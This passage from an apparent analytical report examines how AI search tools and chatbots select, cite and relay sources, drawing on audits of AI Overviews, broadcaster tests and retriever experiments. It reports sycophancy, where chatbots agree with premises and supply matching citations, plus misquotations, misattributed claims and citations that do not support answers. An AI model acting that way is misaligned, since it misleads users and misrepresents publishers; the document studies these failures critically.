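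Google may show people an AI answer they didn't ask for. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. Longer searches and those that began with a question word were more likely to produce one. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found a much higher rate, 51.5%, on a different set of real users' queries, but a similar pattern. For example, "How do I clean a pizza stone?" is more likely to bring up an AI Overview than "pizza stone". So people who say more precisely what they want to know are more likely to get a summary, but the delivery rule requires them to be precise about which source they want.

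### The case for answering the question

The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, in *Google Search's AI is (or should be) about cognitive load*, argues that links alone serve many people badly because people write web pages for their own reasons, such as selling shoes or informing a hospital's patients. Nobody earns anything by answering someone who wonders whether better shoes would help their plantar fasciitis, a painful heel condition. Their search brings up shoe companies that say yes, long medical pages that mention shoes near the end, and a study of insoles from a Lithuanian journal. Caulfield compares piecing together an answer from such results to putting together a suit in a thrift shop from clothes made for other people.

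Sifting through search results is tiring. In more than a decade of watching students search, Caulfield found that the results that addressed their question directly were almost always the poorest ones or sales pitches. Skilled searchers learned to look for a broader topic, pick a good page, and use the browser's find command to reach the relevant lines. Most people never learned this, although Caulfield thinks it is easy to teach. An AI summary can spare them the skimming by showing roughly what the results agree on and which terms to look out for.

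If this is right, the delivery rule does little for such a person, because no author has written the message they want. A system could relay ten documents unaltered and still leave the person with the work they hoped to avoid.

Caulfield is still ambivalent. He calls Google's summary on plantar fasciitis "an answer from nowhere" because he could not tell whether the advice came from the Mayo Clinic or a shoe company. When he read the results himself, he kept finding advice he had not asked for, to wear shoes indoors as well, and it turned out to be one of the more important things he learned. He would like people to treat the summary as the first step of a search, but worries that they won't because it looks like an answer. The browsing data offer some support for this worry, since people ended their session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without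 one. Chapekis and colleagues cannot say whether the summaries caused the difference, and some of these people had presumably found what they needed.

### When the system guesses

To answer a question, a system has to work out what the person meant by it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts contained more than 20 words, but almost all the systems' searches contained fewer than about 15. On ChatGPT and Claude, most of the new terms in the first searches came from the conversation history rather than the latest message. When a system searched several times, its searches grew more specific, with added dates, places and names.

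Much of this is helpful. Someone who mentioned their kidney disease ten messages ago would probably want a search about an antibiotic to account for the disease, unless they are now asking on behalf of their daughter, which the system may be unable to detect.

Systems also differ in whether they search the web for a given question. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The operator's instructions explain part of such differences. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 of the prompts under its own instructions and on 478 under those written for GPT-5.3-chat. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the gap between o4-mini and GPT-5.3-chat must come from the models themselves.

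The danger is that the system replaces the person's request with its own version. In *34 posts tagged “ai-assisted-search”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes testing several models in 2025 to see how well they turned furniture searches into filters for a shop's database. A very small model turned "red loveseat" into a search for a sofa. A shopper would notice because the screen would fill with sofas, but someone who receives a paragraph of prose cannot see what the system searched for. Willison liked Google's AI Mode but complained that it displayed "running 5 searches" without showing what they were, which he needs to know to judge the results.

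Following a request literally can also fail the person who made it. Willison quotes Ben Stolovitz, who uses chatbots to look for research literature and finds that ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations to match. Ceron and colleagues found that sycophancy, or telling people what they seem to want to hear, was among the most frequent failures in the answers they evaluated. Someone who asks for evidence that the antibiotic is dangerous will probably get some, with links. The system has, in a narrow sense, done as they asked, but if they wanted to know whether the antibiotic is dangerous, a system that looked beyond their words would have served them better.

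Outsiders cannot easily settle which reading was right. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they meant by it. They had three experts judge 100 of the paired answers. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those users may have voted carelessly, but a regulator deciding whether a system understood its users would face the same difficulty.

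Stating a request explicitly does not always change an AI's response much. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested mental health questions with and without the words "List your Sources." With the instruction, the average number of citations rose from 16.6 to 19.9, almost entirely because of ChatGPT, while on Google's AI Overviews it fell slightly. The kinds of source cited barely changed. The instruction may have been redundant, since these systems list sources anyway.

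### A test for model preference

A system may favour certain sources or views for reasons that have nothing to do with the person, rather than because it guessed wrongly what they wanted. A *model preference* is any regular tendency in what a system selects or says that the request does not account for, whether it comes from training, retrieval or the operator's choices. A request can account for a tendency without spelling it out. For example, someone who asks for the latest dosage advice has asked for recent sources, so a tendency to pick recent ones in reply is not a model preference.

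A counterfactual test can detect many such tendencies. The tester keeps the request and the candidate sources fixed, changes one feature that the request does not mention, and sees whether the output changes. For the antibiotic request, the tester could give the system the same ten documents each time and change only one detail, such as the author's name on the guideline, whether the guideline's publisher has a licensing deal with the operator, or the political leaning of a newspaper that reports on the drug. If the system cites the guideline with probability *p* before the change and *q* after it, the size of the preference is the difference between *p* and *q*.

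In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 12 models in shopping, hotel and academic search. They paired results that met the same requirements, one from a site the model had tended to favour in earlier searches and one from a site it had tended to avoid. They then swapped the site names and web addresses but left the titles and descriptions alone. They showed each pair in both orders because models can also favour an item for its position in a list. In all three areas, every model chose the same item more often when it carried the favoured site's name. The difference ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, though a few of the results could be due to chance.

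The swap shows that the label itself made a difference, which a count of citations cannot show. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to the BBC, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it. This gap need not reflect a preference in either model. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers to stay away and has threatened legal action against firms that take its content without permission, so it was not a willing sender under the delivery rule. An operator that complies will cite the BBC less, regardless of how often its model would otherwise cite it.

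The test holds the candidates fixed, so it cannot detect a preference in how the system chooses which pages become candidates. A tester would have to change the feature in the index and rerun the whole search to detect that.

A deeper difficulty in interpreting a positive result is that readers want systems to weigh some features they never mention. Haddad and colleagues found that about 11% of queries to Asta set conditions on the type or quality of publication, such as "highly reputable" journals. The rest set no such conditions, but they were hardly requests for disreputable journals. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) attached the names of different journals to papers with equivalent content and asked models to choose between them. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19%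 of the time for papers on computer vision. Many readers would welcome that pattern, though Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable in general.

Other results are much harder to defend. The same study found that models often judged a news outlet's prestige differently depending on whether its label gave its age in years or its founding year, although both carry the same information. The test can show that a feature affects a system's output, but whether it should do so depends on what the reader would want, which again has to be guessed.

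Some preferences are partly guesses about how to meet the request. Song and colleagues noticed that when a shopper set a price limit and a listing gave no price, models would justify choosing a favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the favoured shop's share in all five models tested, by between 2.8 and 28.3 percentage points. So part of the preference was a rough attempt to meet the shopper's price limit, though only a small part in some models. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured shop about 94% of the time.

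The test also has a statistical limit, since the same system can give different answers to the same question. Willison relays Caulfield's example of a common piece of misinformation that AI Mode usually handled correctly but occasionally got wrong. Suppose a system cites the guideline in 60% of runs. Two runs with nothing changed will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a tester who compares one run before a change with one run after it will see a "preference" almost half the time even if there is none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs nearly 400 runs of each version. Researchers with direct access to a model can turn off most of the randomness, as Song and colleagues did, but users of a public chatbot generally cannot.

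## How accurately do AI systems relay their sources?

An AI system can understand a question, find the right source and then misreport it. *Fidelity* is the extent to which an output conveys its source's content without error, distortion or misleading omission. An output can be faithful to its source and still be untrue. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot about bird flu in 2025, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The answer matched its source but was almost twenty years out of date.

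An answer can also be true without being faithful to any source. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled the monastery, and every chatbot caught the false premise. But a chatbot could pass this test by answering correctly and linking to a page about something else.

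*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Fidelity mostly concerns the second question.

### News answers

The Copilot example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest tests of AI news answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", and told the systems to use its own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks for the test. Their journalists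 then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding value judgements that the source did not make).

The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

Gemini pushed the overall figure up. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three systems, and most of Gemini's problems concerned sourcing. About 42% of its answers had no link to any specific page. In 54%, it used phrases such as "according to RTVE" with no supporting link or with a link to a different organisation. The EBU suspects that Gemini was following the instruction about sources by naming them in the text without linking to them. An answer with no link can still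 be accurate, so a narrower figure is more useful for judging fidelity. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's reporting, 15% contained significant inaccuracies.

Even this is not a general error rate. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the EBU thinks this is partly because journalists applied the scale differently. The share also varied by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The graders also worked for organisations with an interest in the result, since the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. But the published examples quote the answers next to the sources, and many of the errors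 are obvious.

### Wrong sources and altered words

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested something closer to the exact-match rule. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, copied an excerpt from each, and asked eight AI search tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Each query had one right answer, and the researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

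CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong in tests from February 2025. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts. ChatGPT identified the wrong article 134 times but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Grok 3 produced 154 citations that led to error pages.

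Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, which would justify answering that the article could not be found, but not naming a different one.

Some tools identified the right article but cited a copy instead of the original. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet its paid version cited copies on other sites for three of the ten Tribune excerpts. A reader who follows such a link gets the article they wanted, but the publisher loses the visit. Because the author is an endpoint as well as the reader, the delivery is incomplete.

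AI systems sometimes get direct quotations wrong, even though these should be the easiest thing to get right because the system only has to copy. Among the 1,053 answers in the EBU study that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, its answer included a section headed "Key Quotes" that misquoted the general secretary of the Unite union. She had complained of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted her as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" and the lack of "any compensation". It also attributed a statement to a council spokesperson that the BBC could not find in the cited source or anywhere else.

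The altered quotation keeps roughly the same meaning and would be acceptable as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks make it false because readers will take the words as hers. In another case, ChatGPT copied the words correctly but attributed them to the wrong person. It said President Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the cited article named the speaker, a Ukrainian minister.

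### Claims that the source does not support

A more common failure is a real link to a page that does not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it. Sometimes the page contradicts the answer. ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but cited an SRF article that described the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

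The EBU's journalists reported that checking the citations in a single answer by hand could take several hours. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues automated the job for medical answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Their program, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into separate statements and uses a language model to compare each one with the pages cited for it. They ran it on seven models and 800 questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. Web search helped, but about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search still lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

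The last two figures come from the same test but differ because an answer counts as fully supported only if every claim in it is supported. Suppose an answer makes *n* claims, each supported with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is supported is then *pⁿ*. With ten claims and *p* = 0.97, that is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The operator could therefore truthfully advertise that its sources support 97% of its claims even though about one answer in four contains an unsupported claim. For 90% of ten-claim answers to be fully supported, the rate per claim would have to be about 99%.

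In practice the failures are not independent, because one outdated page can make every sentence that relies on it wrong. If 3% of claims are unsupported on average, the share of ten-claim answers with a flaw could be as low as 3%, if every claim in each flawed answer is unsupported, or as high as 30%, if no answer has more than one flaw. If failures were independent, the share would be 26%. In the GPT-4o results, more than 50% of answers were fully supported, which suggests that failures cluster. If 30% of statements failed independently, only 34% of three-statement answers would be fully supported, and the share would be lower for longer answers.

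Someone who wants one date from a long answer cares about the error rate per claim, while someone who will follow a whole page of medical advice cares about the error rate per answer. Neither rate measures how serious an error is, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong year of publication.

An answer can score perfectly on either rate and still be unreliable if its sources are unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) similarly splits answers into small units, but also records whether the page supporting each unit is credible. A faithful summary of a disinformation site would pass the check for support but fail the check for credibility. How systems choose their sources is a separate question from how accurately they report them.

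### Lost qualifications and misleading omissions

AI summaries of research often keep a finding and drop its limits. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as changing "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective", or turning a description of results into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by humans.

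Models told to avoid inaccuracies were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as models simply asked for a summary. A reader who asks for accuracy, which is the very request the delivery rule would honour, may therefore get a less faithful summary than one who doesn't.

AI answers about the news can present an opinion as fact. Copilot, for example, told Czech Radio as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, but this was the opinion of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in the interview Copilot used as its source. The journalists in the EBU study found significant problems of this kind in 6% of answers.

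Omissions can be just as misleading when every remaining word is correct. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source mentioned 219 events, but researchers had enough information to study only 29 of them in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%, but a reader of the answer would calculate 11%.

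Many cases are harder to judge than that one. When Czech Radio asked about China's exports, Copilot drew on an article about a debate between two opposing views and gave only one of them. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with around 10% for the other systems. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. To call an omission misleading, a grader has to decide what a reader needed to know. The EBU's standard was that a non-expert should get a complete answer that does not mislead, but two careful journalists could disagree about whether the same short answer meets it.

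### Rewriting nobody asked for

AI systems can also misreport sources when no one has asked them a question. In December 2024 Apple's iPhone software, which used AI to condense notifications, combined several BBC News alerts into a summary that falsely said Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione was in custody, accused of murdering a health insurer's chief executive. The summary appeared under the BBC's name and logo. The BBC complained, and after further errors Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. It later brought them back with a warning that summarising may change the meaning of a headline.

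Google has done something similar in Discover, the news feed in its phone app. The Verge reported in December 2025 that Google was replacing some publishers' headlines with very short ones written by AI. An Ars Technica article about the likely cost of Valve's Steam Machine, a games console, appeared under the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", although Valve had not revealed the price. Google described the new headlines as a small experiment.

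These mistakes are less serious than many in the chatbot tests, but they breach the delivery rule more clearly. Someone who turns on alerts from BBC News has made a standing request, as they would by following an account, and the BBC has written a headline and sent it to them. Even an accurate summary from Apple would have replaced the message that the BBC sent and the user had asked to receive. The case is different for a user who switches the summaries on, because they have asked for the condensed version.

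### Which failures break the delivery rule

The rule clearly forbids giving someone a different article from the one they requested, and changing words inside quotation marks. Both violations are easy to check against the original.

The end-to-end principle also forbids attributing a claim to a source that does not make it, which amounts to delivering a message nobody sent. This breach is less familiar, since the principle's supporters mostly worry about messages that never arrive. When SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini listed SVT among his critics, so a reader would have received, under SVT's name, an opinion that SVT had not expressed. In Doctorow's telephone example, this would be like calling Tony's Pizza and reaching an impostor who takes the order. If Gemini had offered the same opinion without naming a source, the answer might have been wrong or biased, but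 it would not have misdelivered a source's message.

Lost qualifications are harder to classify. A translation that drops "in this study" is defective because the reader asked for every sentence. A reader who asks for a two-line summary has accepted that some qualifications will be dropped, so the summary breaks the rule only if it contradicts the source. The figure of 25 out of 219 contradicts its source, but many overgeneralised summaries of research do not, because a paper that reports an effect in one group of patients rarely rules out a general effect.

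The delivery rule provides the least guidance on misleading omissions. Copilot's account of one side of the debate on Chinese exports may have reported that side accurately. To fault it, a regulator would need to decide how much of the other side belonged in a short answer. Supporters of the rule chose it largely to avoid such judgements.

### What had improved by late 2026

The systems in most of these tests are now out of date. In 2025, the BBC compared its part of the EBU study with a test it had run in December 2024 and found that the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%. Missing context fell from 22% to 13%, but inaccuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of three of the four systems and the second used free ones, which may hide some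 progress. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which would have made it easier.

*Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (Ekenci and Altan, 2026) covers a longer interval. Ekenci and Altan put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, and two urologists judged the answers against the medical guidelines in force at the time. Fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57. Four answers improved and none got worse, but if improvement and decline were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. To reach the usual standard of statistical significance, the newer model would have had to fix at least six of the eight flawed answers and make none worse.

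They also asked ChatGPT for references after each answer. The share of sources from reputable publishers and institutions rose from 77.4% to 96.9%. The share that fully supported the claims rose much less, from 80.1% to 86.4%, a borderline result. In 2026 only six sources, or 2.6%, gave no support at all, and the others that fell short supported part of a claim or only the general topic. The test measured how well ChatGPT could find support for an answer it had already given, which is not quite the same as how accurately it reports a source it has read.

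*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots also did well in NPR's propaganda test, but that the AI summaries above ordinary search results did worse. Far more is known about chatbots than about these summaries. The EBU, for example, left AI Overviews out of its study because Google often did not show them for current news questions. Results for chatbots may therefore give too favourable a picture of the AI answers that people see when they search.

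The errors that remain in the newer tests are mostly lost qualifications. All four of the flawed answers that Ekenci and Altan found in 2026 were broadly right but too simple or too general. One gave radiotherapy a wider role than current guidelines do. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports a similar pattern in answers about British public affairs. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff graded the replies to 22 of the questions, on topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But some answers gave old figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

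## Which sources do AI systems favour, and why?

An AI system can report every source accurately and still mislead people if it regularly picks some kinds of source over others for reasons unrelated to their question. Several research teams have measured which sources AI search tools cite, but they disagree even about the direction of the bias, partly because they compare the tools with different baselines.

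### An audit in 243 countries

One of the largest audits, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers ran the same set of nearly 12,000 real search queries on Google in 2024 and again in 2025, which they count as 24,000 queries. The first round covered the only seven countries that had AI Overviews in 2024, and the second covered 243 countries. Together they produced 2.8 million results. Because the queries stayed the same, changes in users' habits cannot explain why AI answers became more common. All the queries were in English, so the rates may differ for searches in other languages.

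Between the two rounds, the number of countries with AI Overviews rose from 7 to 229. In 2025, Google gave an AI answer to 60% of questions, 37% of statements and 12% of navigational searches, in which people look for a particular website. In the original seven countries, it did so for 15% of navigational searches, more than four times the share a year earlier. The exact-match rule is meant for searches like these, and an AI Overview can push the website's link further down the screen. Most brand names were labelled as navigational, so some people making these searches may have wanted more than a link.

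Aral and colleagues then compared the links in AI Overviews with the ordinary results for the same searches. AI Overviews linked more often to the thousand most visited websites and less often to little-visited ones. They cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones. They also cited fewer left-leaning outlets and more centrist and right-leaning ones.

The last two findings depend on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that grades media outlets on factual reporting and political bias. MBFC had rated only about a fifth of the domains in the results, so the findings don't cover the rest. Aral and colleagues also merged MBFC's medium and low tiers into one "low credibility" group, which puts an outlet with a patchy record alongside a conspiracy site. With millions of results, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

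The finding on little-visited sites also has a weakness. Aral and colleagues measured popularity with a list of the million most requested domains. About 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from this list, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results, which suggests that AI Overviews cited slightly more of the most obscure sites. The discrepancy may arise because the main comparison includes only searches that returned both kinds of result.

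They also found that AI answers were less varied than ordinary results. They converted each sentence of an AI Overview, and each snippet on a page of ordinary results, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the distance between every pair. AI Overviews scored lower on every topic. This was still true in a random sample of about a quarter of the queries after a program had paraphrased the text to even out the writing style. But a good encyclopedia paragraph would probably also score lower than a page of snippets, because its sentences are meant to fit together, while the snippets come from separate authors.

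### The jump in Covid answers

Google gave AI answers to 1% of the Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Only half of these answers showed any references, compared with 92% of AI answers on other subjects.

Aral and colleagues attribute the jump to a change of government in the United States. The Biden administration had pressed platforms to limit Covid misinformation, and President Trump signed an order condemning this policy on the first day of his second term. AI answers about Covid then increased "almost overnight", they write. Their data cannot establish that timing, because the two rounds of searches were nearly ten months apart. Google could have made the change at any point in between, and for other reasons. AI answers became more common on every topic, and Google says it holds them back on rapidly changing subjects. Covid was changing less rapidly by 2025.

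The 2024 figure looks deliberate, since 51% of other health queries received AI answers that year. Google probably had a special policy for Covid and dropped it, though the sample contained only 74 Covid queries and we can only guess why the policy changed.

Google's choices about countries are easier to see. Aral and colleagues were surprised that France, like Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba, had no AI Overviews in 2025. Google launched them in France, together with AI Mode, on 22 July 2026, according to Boero's *Google lance aujourd'hui la plus grosse révolution de son histoire* (2026). It didn't consult press publishers, according to the headline of Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026).

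### Is ordinary search a fair baseline?

Aral and colleagues' claim that AI Overviews favour certain sources is a comparison with Google's ordinary results. But those results are also ranked in a way that favours some sources over others, and for most queries there is no neutral ranking to use instead.

The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covered 55,393 trending searches run from the United States in March and April 2026. It scored sources on a credibility scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. The sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for those on the first page of results, which contradicts Aral and colleagues. MBFC's ratings also favoured AI Overviews, so the choice of rating does not explain the disagreement. Another measure, based on how news sites link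 to one another, showed no clear difference.

Much of the gap came from the bottom of the page. Xu and colleagues had counted every link on it, about 32 on average, and half of these led to social media and other sites where users post their own material. When they counted only the top results, the advantage disappeared:

| Ordinary results counted | Credibility of AI Overview sources | Credibility of ordinary results |
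|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The AI Overview figures vary a little because each row covers a slightly different set of searches. The table could support the claim that AI Overviews are better than ordinary search or that they are worse, depending on how far down the page people would otherwise have read. For someone who always opened the first link, AI Overviews are slightly worse.

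This does not fully reconcile the two studies, because AI Overviews also beat the first ten links, roughly what people think of as a page of results. The teams searched at different times and for different things. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport.

Medical searches show a similar pattern. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited more commercial health publishers and fewer academic and government health sites than the top five ordinary results. Someone with a question about antibiotics might therefore be less likely to see the national agency's guideline. However, Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the whole page and found that the Overviews' health sources were more credible.

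The evidence on popular websites is just as divided. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 37.8% of ordinary results came from the thousand most popular sites, 1.3 percentage points more than for AI Overviews. The gap was much larger for the top source, which came from one of these sites in 52.7% of ordinary searches and 40.0% of AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found that the five most common sites supplied 47% of first-page links but 20% of AI Overview citations. Both results go against the claim that AI search concentrates attention on big websites, so that claim remains unsettled.

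Many studies also report that AI tools and Google cite different pages. For example, *Navigating the Shift* (2026) sent 1,000 queries such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones" to four AI systems and found little overlap between their sources and Google's results. But two ordinary search engines can differ just as much. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* scored the similarity of ranked lists from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top positions. Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews scored 0.23, while Google and Bing scored 0.14 on a smaller set of queries. A difference from Google's results is therefore not enough to show that an AI tool is biased.

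Google's ordinary results are a sensible baseline for a publisher whose business depends on them and who wants to know what AI Overviews will change, but a poor one for deciding whether a system favours something its users did not ask for. The counterfactual test avoids this problem by changing one feature of a source and comparing the same system's results before and after. Such experiments also reveal more about causes, though most are done in laboratories.

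### Retrievers that favour machine-written text

One possible cause is the retriever, the program that finds candidate documents. Older retrievers mostly match the words in a query. Neural retrievers convert the query and each document into lists of numbers and pick the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had a language model rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. They told it only to rewrite the text, so each copy had almost the same meaning as its original and was equally relevant to any query. When they mixed the copies with the originals, neural retrievers tended to rank the copies higher, which the researchers called "source bias". The bias was even stronger in re-rankers, the programs that put a retriever's first selection into a final order.

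Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human writing, which means that a language model finds its words easier to predict. Researchers suspected that this was why neural retrievers favoured it. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this into a theory that, because neural retrievers start out as language models, what they learned about predicting words affects how they later judge relevance. If so, the bias would be very hard to avoid.

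Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the bias toward machine-written text but disputed that it is inherent. All the retrievers they had used to reproduce it had received extra training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant, so they tested several retrievers before and after this training. Before it, the retriever Contriever put the right human-written abstract first for 27.7% of queries and the machine-written copy first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers had mixed preferences before the training, but all favoured machine-written text afterwards.

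*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections of documents. It traces the pattern to training examples from MS MARCO, where the passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest. A retriever can therefore learn to treat good prose as a sign of relevance. Machine-written text has the same qualities, so such a retriever favours it too.

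The two 2026 papers agree that training causes the bias but differ on the role of perplexity. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' internal representations and found that it predicted relevance barely better than chance. Huang and colleagues think it plays some part, but its correlation with a retriever's scores was very weak in their results, at about −0.03 to −0.02. Fluency, as measured by perplexity, therefore explains little of how a retriever ranks documents.

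All of these experiments used research retrievers, and nobody outside Google or OpenAI can say how strong the effect is in their products. The copies also kept the facts of the originals, whereas much machine-written text on the web may not. Some readers would welcome a clearer version of the same passage. But the bias could let a content farm outrank Housefresh, the small site that tests air purifiers, by using AI to rewrite Housefresh's own reviews.

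The baseline problem is especially serious here because comparing AI answers with ordinary search results will not reveal the bias if the search engine uses a neural retriever that shares it. Keyword matching would not provide a neutral baseline either, since keyword methods also vary in whether they favour human or machine text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

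### Judging a text by its author

The language model that writes the answer may receive a source's name as well as its text, which can reverse the preference for machine-written text. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) labelled each document as written by a human or an AI, then asked three models to answer questions and cite their sources. The labels changed the quality of the citations by 3% to 18%, and the models could favour documents labelled as human-written.

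Another experiment, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found a weaker effect. Models tended to agree slightly less with a statement when told that an AI had written it than when told that a person had. Several models agreed most when they had no information about the author. OpenAI's o3-mini instead agreed more when the statement had either label, but by less than 1%.

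The experiments on source bias do not show that AI systems favour their own writing, because Dai and colleagues used one program to write the copies and others to rank them. A test for self-preference would have to compare a model's own text with equally good text from other models. In Xion and Nejdl's closest result to self-preference, retrievers trained on machine-written passages developed a strong preference for such passages. That could become a problem if companies train retrievers on a web increasingly full of them.

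Models also respond to the reputation of a source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information, some of it with a named source. Almost all of them preferred information attributed to an institution. This preference weakened but did not disappear when the researchers removed the mention of sources from the instructions to the models. Names of individuals had mixed effects.

When AI systems choose news sources by reputation, they can also favour a political leaning. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that language models cited left-leaning outlets considerably more often than retrievers did. The models responded to the outlets' names rather than the articles' content. They recognised an outlet's leaning almost perfectly from its name, but could hardly tell an article's leaning from its text.

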